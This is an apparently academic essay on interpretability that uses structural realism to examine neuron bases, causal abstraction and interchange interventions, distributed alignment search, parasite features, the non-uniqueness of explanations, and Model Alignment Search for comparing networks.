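Axes can recur across networks even if individual neurons don't stand for recognizable concepts. Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, because many neurons respond to unrelated inputs. For example, one neuron in the image network InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction spread over many neurons.

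Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that researchers had misread this evidence. Cammarata had helped find the best-known example of superposition, a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into several dog neurons. Cammarata re-examined the circuit and found that no later neuron recovered the car from that combination. Retraining InceptionV1 with newer architectural improvements made 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret, compared with almost none before. Cammarata calls the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation its "poles", and estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B about 90 percent of poles have one main job and another 7 percent or so have two related jobs. Cammarata grants that these figures depend on how one treats weak activations and on what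 counts as a single thing.

Testing whether a network depends on only a few neurons at a time takes less judgment. In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) set the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in the expert layers of another Qwen model to zero, and its prediction loss rose by only 2.9 percent. This result matters for rotations because they can change how many units are active. The dog's activation vector after ReLU, (0, 1.5), has one active unit, but rotating it by 45 degrees gives (−1.06, 1.06), which has two. Tigges and colleagues also find that most neurons have one dominant role, though some have several unrelated ones.

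*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) replied by applying the same limit on loss to 23 open models. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each word fragment fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent as the models grew, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. This is a good objection to the hope that people can easily follow what a large model does, but not to the reality of the axes, since a calculation can involve many neurons and still depend on which ones they are. The post leaves the 90 percent figure for a later test.

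Anthropic researchers have also moved away from the company's 2023 position. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the residual stream instead of what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model promotes the word "John" in two unrelated prompts, one about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and one about who wrote the last of the four Gospels. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. This does not quite contradict the older view, because a neuron could respond to cats in one picture and cars in another without contributing both at once.

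Shone and Dunlap's method also fits the symmetries well. As they explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), a neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the stream. Rescaling the neuron changes both factors but not their product. They report that this vector keeps roughly the same meaning when they move it to most other layers, as expected if the whole stream shares one set of coordinates. A measure that rotates each layer separately cannot detect that agreement.

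If these findings hold up, CKA, Procrustes distance and Euclidean RSA leave out something important when applied to MLP neurons, and researchers who want to compare mechanisms should also use a measure like soft matching. The findings do not show the same for the residual stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects features to share directions in the stream, where the need for compression is greater, but not among the neurons, where the interference would be too harmful. On that view, both sides could be right about different parts of the network. Even if the older view of neurons is correct, rotating them before the nonlinear step will still change what the network computes, whether or not anyone can say what each neuron means.

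## Structure defined by interventions

The similarity measures discussed so far use activations recorded while a network processes its inputs normally. In an intervention, a researcher sets an activation to a different value and records the effect on later layers. This evidence suits realists who think structure consists of causal or modal relations, as Ladyman did when he introduced ontic structural realism.

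### Causal and modal realists

In *Structuralism as a form of scientific realism*, Chakravartty (2004) identifies structures with relations between causal properties, which dispose things to behave in certain ways. Other philosophers hold that structure itself is modal. In *Ontic structural realism and modality*, Berenstain and Ladyman (2012) argue that causes, laws, equilibrium and probability all concern what could or must happen, so anyone who believes our best theories must accept modal structure as part of the world. Ladyman and Ross had already included such modality in their realism in 2007, but according to Esfeld (2009), in *The modal nature of structures in ontic structural realism*, nobody had explained what it is. Esfeld proposes that fundamental physical structures are powers, so their nature is to produce certain effects.

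Defining structure by interventions gives the realist a reply to Newman, who showed that a relation with any given pattern exists wherever there are enough objects. Having enough objects does not guarantee that changing one of them would change another. For example, the claim that setting unit 1 to a high value would make a network answer "vehicle" can be false no matter how many states the network has.

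Psillos (2012), in *Adding modality to ontic structuralism*, objects that modal structure must meet two conflicting requirements. It must be abstract enough to be independent of any concrete system, and concrete enough to be part of what makes a system behave as it does. Saatsi (2017), in *Structuralism with and without causation*, argues that structuralists should not describe fundamental physics in causal terms but allows for causation elsewhere, so this argument matters little for neural networks. Psillos's tension does arise for them, because many networks can share an algorithm, but each produces its outputs through its own weights. Researchers therefore need to say when a particular network has an algorithm's causal structure.

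### Exchanging activations between two inputs

Causal abstraction is the usual way to say this. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, treat an algorithm as a set of variables, each calculated from others, so that a researcher can intervene on it as on a network. Let τ translate states of the network into states of the algorithm, and let ω translate interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every permitted intervention i,

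τ(result of the network under i) = result of the algorithm under ω(i).

Their example is a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. Someone sees two pairs of things and has to say whether the pairs match in being equal or unequal. The answer is yes if both pairs are equal or both are unequal, and no otherwise. A natural algorithm has three steps:

1. Let B₁ be true if the first pair is equal.
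2. Let B₂ be true if the second pair is equal.
3. Answer yes if B₁ and B₂ have the same value.

Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand that does this. Suppose each of the four inputs is 0 or 1. The first layer has four units:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃).

Let a = h₁ + h₂ and b = h₃ + h₄, so a is 0 if the first pair is equal and 1 if it is not, and b does the same for the second pair. The remaining layers calculate

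y = ReLU(|a − b| − 0.99(a + b)),

and the network's answer is yes if y is 0. If both pairs are equal, y is 0. If both are unequal, the sum inside ReLU is −1.98 and y is again 0. If only one is unequal, y is 0.01.

To show that this network implements the algorithm, we have to say which parts of the network represent the algorithm's variables. The proposal is that h₁ and h₂ together represent B₁, which is true when h₁ = h₂, and that h₃ and h₄ represent B₂ in the same way. We can test this with an interchange intervention, which runs the network on one input (the base) but replaces some of its activations with those from another input (the source).

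| Run | Inputs | h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄ | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0, 0 and 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | no |
| Source | 1, 0 and 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.01 | no |
| Base, with h₁ and h₂ from the source | 0, 0 and 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | yes |
| Base, with h₁ and h₃ from the source | 0, 0 and 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.01 | no |

In the third row, the algorithm takes B₁ (false) from the source and B₂ (false) from the base, so it also answers yes. This agreement is good evidence for the proposal, because the answer to each input on its own is no. The proposal passes every other test of this kind, since an exchange can only produce the four combinations of a and b that the network already handles correctly. The last row tests the mistaken proposal that h₁ and h₃ stand for B₁. The algorithm still predicts yes, but the network answers no.

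These tests can give a different measure of similarity than distances do. The unequal pairs 1, 0 and 0, 1 put h₁ and h₂ at (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are 1.4 apart, while an equal pair puts them at (0, 0), which is 1 away from either. The two unequal pairs are therefore farther from each other than from the equal pair, but exchanging (1, 0) for (0, 1) never changes the answer, so the larger distance doesn't matter for this task.

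Trained networks are rarely so tidy. Suppose we rotate the four activations after ReLU and let the next weights undo the rotation. The network gives the same answers, but each unit may now carry information about both pairs. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and several co-workers developed, therefore looks for a suitable rotation. If h is the activation vector for the base and s the one for the source, both written as columns, the new activation vector is

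h′ = Q⁻¹[(I − D)Qh + DQs],

where Q is an orthogonal matrix and D is a diagonal matrix with ones for the coordinates to exchange and zeros elsewhere. The method leaves the network's weights alone and adjusts Q by gradient descent until the network's answers match the algorithm's. The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of new base and source pairs on which they match. Geiger and colleagues report that in a network trained on the two-pairs task, researchers found no set of units that stood for B₁ or B₂, but did find the variables after a rotation.

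### Aligning any network with any algorithm

The definition of causal abstraction does not require the alignment map to be a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, ask what happens if each layer may have any one-to-one map. They prove that every algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of every network that meets five conditions:

1. There are at most countably many inputs, as with digital images or strings of text.
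2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
3. From every layer, some setting of the activations would produce each possible output.
4. The network is deep and wide enough to give each variable of the algorithm a coordinate of its own, in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in every layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The theorem covers interventions that, like interchange interventions, use only values that some input can produce. The proof constructs the map one layer at a time:

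1. Only countably many activation vectors can arise in a layer, but there are uncountably many real numbers. We can therefore choose a map that gives each of these vectors a different number in *every* coordinate. Each coordinate is then like a serial number for the layer's whole state, and we can work out the value of any variable of the algorithm from it.
2. An exchange combines coordinates from different states. Most of these combinations never arise without an intervention, so we may decide which activation vector each one translates back into.
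3. For each combination, work out the algorithm's answer, then choose an unused activation vector that makes the rest of the network give that answer. By condition 3 there is at least one, and small changes to it leave the answer the same, so there are uncountably many. Enough remain for every combination to have its own.
4. The spare coordinate carries the serial number forward, so the next layer can use the same construction.

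The map thus contains a list of the algorithm's outputs for every possible exchange, and the network only has to be able to produce them. The hand-built network shows why the second condition matters. The inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) both set h₁ and h₂ to 0, so no map can recover x₁ from the first layer. An algorithm that stores x₁ there therefore cannot be aligned with the network. With unlimited maps, we learn little more from a successful alignment than that the layer keeps the relevant inputs apart and that the outputs are right. This is close to Newman's result, in which only the number of objects remained.

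Most Transformers meet the second condition. Sutter and colleagues prove that it holds for almost every choice of random starting weights if we ignore rounding, and they argue that the other conditions are also reasonable in practice.

Sutter and colleagues tested whether maps like those in the theorem can arise in practice. They trained flexible maps, built from reversible neural networks, on a harder version of the two-pairs task with four numbers for each item. In a trained network, the scores for the natural algorithm fell in the third layer when the maps were orthogonal, as earlier work had found, but were nearly perfect in every layer when the maps were flexible. The flexible maps also scored over 80 percent on a network with random weights.

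They then tested Pythia language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is named first or second. Only the two larger models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learned the task. Yet the flexible maps aligned the algorithm almost perfectly with randomly initialized models of every size. The theorem does not cover this case, because it assumes a network that solves the task.

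Scores were low in two cases. In the first, the test sentences used names that had not appeared while the map was being trained. In the second, on the two-pairs task, no map could align an algorithm that copies the first item, and scores stayed around 50 percent. Sutter and colleagues think the maps lacked capacity, because the layers seemed to contain the first item. Geiger and colleagues argue that the theorem matters less in practice because such maps are hard to learn. That is fair for this algorithm, but the maps for the other algorithms were learnable, even on random networks.

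### How the choice of group returns

Restricting the alignment maps avoids the theorem, but the restriction is a choice of invariance group. Suppose we replace a layer's activations h by Vh and adjust the following weights so that the outputs stay the same. If φ was a successful alignment map for h, then φV⁻¹ is one for Vh. If the permitted maps form a group that contains V, φV⁻¹ is also permitted, so the best score cannot change. If V lies outside the group, the best score may change even though the outputs do not.

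| Permitted alignment maps | What the test takes for granted |
|---|---|
| Reordering of units | Individual units |
| Orthogonal maps | Distances and angles |
| Invertible linear maps | Linear relations |
| All one-to-one maps | Which states are distinct |

Researchers have to choose one of these candidates before they can calculate an intervention's score, which makes it hard to use interventions to decide between them. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma, because linear maps may miss variables that a network encodes nonlinearly, while with unlimited maps we find whatever we look for. Nonlinear codes do exist in small recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence, which, according to Geiger and colleagues, store each symbol as a direction and its position as an order of magnitude. They knew of no causal variable with a nonlinear code in a pretrained large language model. This is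 some evidence for using linear maps on those models, but most searches have looked only for linear codes.

The architecture's symmetries partly determine which maps the test should permit. If changing other weights can undo a map, the test should permit it, because otherwise the result would depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. In a residual stream with RMSNorm, the permitted maps therefore include at least the orthogonal ones. But symmetry gives no reason to exclude other maps, because a network can use a variable whose encoding is more complicated than the network's symmetries.

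### Parasite features

Even linear maps can connect things that a network keeps separate. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple way this happens. For example, a language model might have a coordinate, g, that is −1 if the subject of a sentence is a man and 1 if it is a woman. Nothing later in the model uses g. Another coordinate, n, controls the verb, which is plural if n is above 0. All the subjects are singular, so n is always −1.

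To test an absurd algorithm in which male subjects take singular verbs and female subjects take plural ones, we can use an alignment map that sends (g, n) to (g + n, g) and treat g + n as the algorithm's variable.

- The base sentence is about a man, so (−1, −1) becomes (−2, −1).
- The source sentence is about a woman, so (1, −1) becomes (0, 1).
- Exchanging the first coordinate gives (0, −1), which translates back to g = −1 and n = 1.

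The verb is now plural, as the absurd algorithm predicts. With the man as the source, n becomes −3 and the verb is singular, as it also predicts. The map has added the difference in gender to the coordinate for number. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call the result a parasite feature, which combines a direction that separates the inputs with an unrelated direction that steers the output.

An orthogonal map is more constrained because it has to read and write along the same direction. In this example, it can move n by at most half the difference in g. That limit is 1, so n can reach 0 but not exceed it. If we double g, the limit rises to 2, and a rotation by 45 degrees makes the verb plural. Nothing reads g, so stretching activation space in this way doesn't change what the model does, but it does change whether DAS finds the parasite.

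Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map can always create such a feature if the two directions exist and differ, and if inputs of the same class lie close enough together along the separating direction. They prove a similar theorem for rotations under stricter conditions. They then looked for such features in trained models, using a rotation followed by an arbitrary invertible linear map on two coordinates. In Pythia-1B, these maps made the subject's gender control the verb's number much more strongly than rotations alone did.

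The second case is more troubling because the algorithm is plausible. A model adding 27 and 64 might have a variable for carrying the one. Earlier researchers had used rotations to look for this variable in Llama 3.1 8B and failed to find it. The slightly more flexible maps appeared to find it, but the direction that changed the answer by 10 was at right angles to the direction that separated sums with a carry from sums without one. The two corresponding directions were not at right angles for the number of the subject in subject–verb agreement, a feature that models do use. Removing the two dimensions of the supposed carry variable reduced addition accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent, while removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1 percent.

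The removal test is strong evidence, though not conclusive, because language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. The right angle is weaker evidence, since an invertible linear map can change it. Angles are meaningful in a residual stream with RMSNorm, and one could use the causal inner product in a last hidden layer, but in both cases we have to accept a metric before we can call the feature spurious. Sutter, Yao and colleagues also found that the same maps could use the carry direction to change answers by amounts other than 10, which is hard to explain if the direction represented a carried one.

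They acknowledge that they have no exact definition of when two directions are "causally independent". They suggest it is enough that the directions concern unrelated things in the training data, or that moving along one does not affect the threshold on the other. The first condition settles the case of gender and number but not the carry, because the carry is related to adding 10.

Parasite features pose a difficulty for modal realists because conditionals such as "if we made this exchange, the verb would be plural" are true. They reflect real facts about what would happen under an intervention, and are misleading only as accounts of what happens without one. A realist who wants modal structure to explain a network's ordinary behavior must therefore say which interventions matter, rather than count every true conditional.

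### One network with many explanations

Restricting the test to individual units does not produce a unique answer either. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks so small that they could enumerate the possible explanations of each one. Their first example has two hidden layers of three units each and computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They tried to match the logic gates of two algorithms with every subset of the units, and found 159 matches with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, some for each algorithm.

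Another analysis worked in the other direction, starting with parts of the network that compute XOR on their own and then interpreting their units as logic gates. This yielded 85 such parts, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each.

The problem grew with the size of the network. As the hidden layers widened from two units to five, the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700, and the median number of interpreted parts rose from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one match. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, at least up to four gates, presumably because it left fewer units idle.

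Some of this variety is harmless, since we should expect to find an algorithm in two places if the network computes the same thing twice. Incompatible algorithms that pass the same test are a more serious problem, because a realist cannot say that the network has the causal structure of one and not the other. Méloux and colleagues compare the situation with classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations postulate different things but make the same predictions. A structural realist would normally look for what the competing descriptions have in common. Here that could be the network's full pattern of causes and effects, which each algorithm simplifies differently. But this pattern is as complicated as the network, and it does not identify which algorithm explains the behavior.

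These toy networks have only a handful of units, and the results might not carry over to large ones. But in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues still found 3,209 valid parts in the last few layers alone. Scale alone is therefore unlikely to solve the problem.

### Implementing an algorithm and explaining behavior

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem about unlimited maps but draw a different conclusion from it. They distinguish between a network implementing an algorithm and the algorithm explaining the network's behavior. In their view, a network implements an algorithm if some translation of its states, however complicated, makes the algorithm a causal abstraction of the network. We can use such a translation to control the network in terms of the algorithm. They compare the theorem to older results, which people usually regard as informative,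 that any agent that performs well enough must contain a model of its environment.

Their own example shows that this notion requires little. Suppose part D₂ of a circuit for the two-pairs task computes the answer directly from all four inputs, as a look-up table might. Another part, D₁, records whether the first pair is equal, but the rest of the circuit doesn't use it. We can define B₁ as D₁, and B₂ as true when D₁ and D₂ agree. In normal operation, B₂ is true exactly when the second pair is equal. To set B₁ to false, we set D₁ to false and rewire D₂ to give the opposite of whether the second pair is equal. If we allow such operations, the circuit counts as implementing the three-step algorithm.

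Most people would deny that the circuit compares the two pairs in this way. Geiger and colleagues think this intuition is about explanation. We usually want to know how a system will handle new inputs and how it will change with further training, rather than to explain a fixed list of answers. A child who uses the three-step algorithm for shapes and faces should also manage shapes and arrows, but a look-up table for shapes and faces gives us no reason to expect that.

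For a state to represent a property in a task, Geiger and colleagues require that it carry information about the property, that the system use that information, and that the state be able to misrepresent the property. In the hand-built network, h₃ and h₄ meet all three conditions for the equality of the second pair, since we can set them to unequal values while the pair is equal, and the network then gives a wrong answer. The third condition is hard to apply to an imperfect network, because some more complicated algorithm will match all its mistakes, and relative to that algorithm the network never misrepresents anything. To say that it made a mistake, we have to prefer a simpler algorithm that fits less well.

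This reply seems right about explanation, but accepting it means giving up the point that matters to an ontic realist. If implementation is this easy to achieve, then whether a network has a certain causal structure depends on the translation, and we prefer one translation over another because of what we want to predict.

### Can generalization or simplicity select the map?

Generalization is the more promising criterion, because it does not refer to linearity or distance. We can train an alignment map on some inputs and test it on others of a different kind. The flexible maps for Pythia fail this test with new names because they had memorized how to treat particular names. Geiger and colleagues also cite work by Huang and others in which variables found with linear maps helped predict whether a model would get unfamiliar versions of a task right, such as a price comparison in Turkish lira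 instead of dollars. A realist can cite this as independent support for linear maps, since the predictions could have failed.

Under this criterion, someone must choose the new inputs, as in RSA, and a map may carry over to new names but not to new languages. The criterion also does not exclude parasites. The maps in *Parasite Features* worked on sentences and sums outside their training data, because the separating direction and the steering direction each generalize. The model's ordinary behavior refutes the absurd rule about gender, since the model does not use plural verbs for women. For addition, the ordinary behavior fits the algorithm, so that case needs a further test, such as removal.

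Simplicity is harder to apply without circular reasoning. We could prefer the map with the fewest layers or the shortest description, but the length of a description depends on the coordinates and operations we start with. Exchanging a single unit is simpler than exchanging a direction only if units are special, and whether they are is part of the question. Méloux and colleagues found that sparsity did not single out one explanation in their networks, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different algorithm. Researchers faced the same problem with probes, small classifiers trained to read a property from a layer, and never agreed on how to weigh accuracy against complexity.

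A comparison with random weights avoids some of this. If a class of maps aligns an algorithm as well with a random network as with a trained one, the alignment comes from the maps rather than from what the network learned, much as a high CKA between shuffled representations comes from chance. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly at every stage of training, while the linear map's score rose with the model's performance. Sutter, Minder and colleagues felt that this favored linear codes but said they could not justify the intuition formally. The comparison with random weights at least partly justifies it, but it rejects only maps that are too flexible and cannot show that a map somewhat more flexible than a linear one would be wrong.

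### Model Alignment Search

Researchers can also use interventions to compare two networks without first proposing a detailed algorithm. In Model Alignment Search (MAS), which Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, introduced, activations move from one network into another. Each network i has its own matrix Qᵢ, which is an orthogonal matrix times a scale factor. If network i receives activations from network j, its new activation vector is

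h′ = Qᵢ⁻¹[(I − Dᵢ)Qᵢhᵢ + DⱼQⱼhⱼ],

with zeros added or rows removed if the layers have different widths. This is the DAS formula with the source taken from another network. The matrices are trained so that, after the exchange, the receiving network behaves as it would if it had the other network's value for the shared variable. Grant trains on exchanges in both directions and within each network, and reports the accuracy in the worst direction.

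RSA and CKA compare tables of relations among inputs, regardless of how the network uses those relations. MAS compares only the part of each activation vector that can play the corresponding role in the other network. Large differences in directions that neither network uses should therefore not lower the MAS score, and the score can still be low when the tables match.

Grant demonstrates the second point with a counting task. A network receives between 1 and 20 symbols and must then produce the same number of responses. Recurrent networks keep a running count in their hidden state. The Transformers recompute the count from the earlier symbols at every step, so putting a different count into one hidden state does not change their later behavior. RSA and CKA gave fairly high similarity scores for the hidden states of the two kinds of network, but MAS gave a low one. A table of distances could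 not have revealed this real difference in modal structure.

A second comparison is less convincing. For the input layers of recurrent networks that differed only in their random initialization, RSA was low and MAS was high. Grant notes that RSA rose almost to its maximum when ordinary correlation replaced rank correlation. So the low RSA score was at least partly due to using ranks, and it does not show that a causal method was needed.

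MAS can also focus on one variable. Grant trained recurrent networks to repeat a count, round it to a multiple of 3, or give its remainder after division by 4. DAS found a variable for number in each network, but the variable transferred less well between networks trained on different tasks. In a more practical test, some copies of a small language model were trained to be toxic. Activations transferred more successfully between toxic copies than between toxic and nontoxic ones, but transfer between nontoxic copies showed no such advantage.

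MAS is stricter than model stitching because it has to leave part of the receiving network's state in place, while stitching replaces the whole activation vector. A stitching map needs only one adequate activation vector for each behavior and can draw on directions that the first network never uses. In the counting networks, stitching worked almost perfectly with a map of rank 2, while MAS and DAS needed about four dimensions.

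MAS still depends on a choice of group, because its matrices are rotations with a scale factor, the same linear maps that CKA ignores. If later weights compensate, rotating or rescaling a network's activations cannot change the best possible MAS score, but stretching one direction can. Grant mentions that the method could use other invertible maps, which would make it more tolerant but also more exposed to the arbitrary alignments that Sutter, Minder and colleagues describe. Grant also concedes that MAS is not guaranteed to remove irrelevant activity, so a rotation might still match a direction that only separates inputs in one network with a direction that affects outputs in the other.

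Brains pose a further problem because researchers can usually record neural activity but not set it. For such cases, Grant adds a training term that pulls the altered activity toward a recorded state in which the variable has the intended value. In tests on artificial networks, this term improved transfer into a network that was treated as if researchers could not intervene on it. Grant could check the improvement only because they could in fact intervene on that network. In a brain, researchers would still need to stimulate neurons, for example with optogenetics, to find out whether the matched activity has the effect that the score implies.
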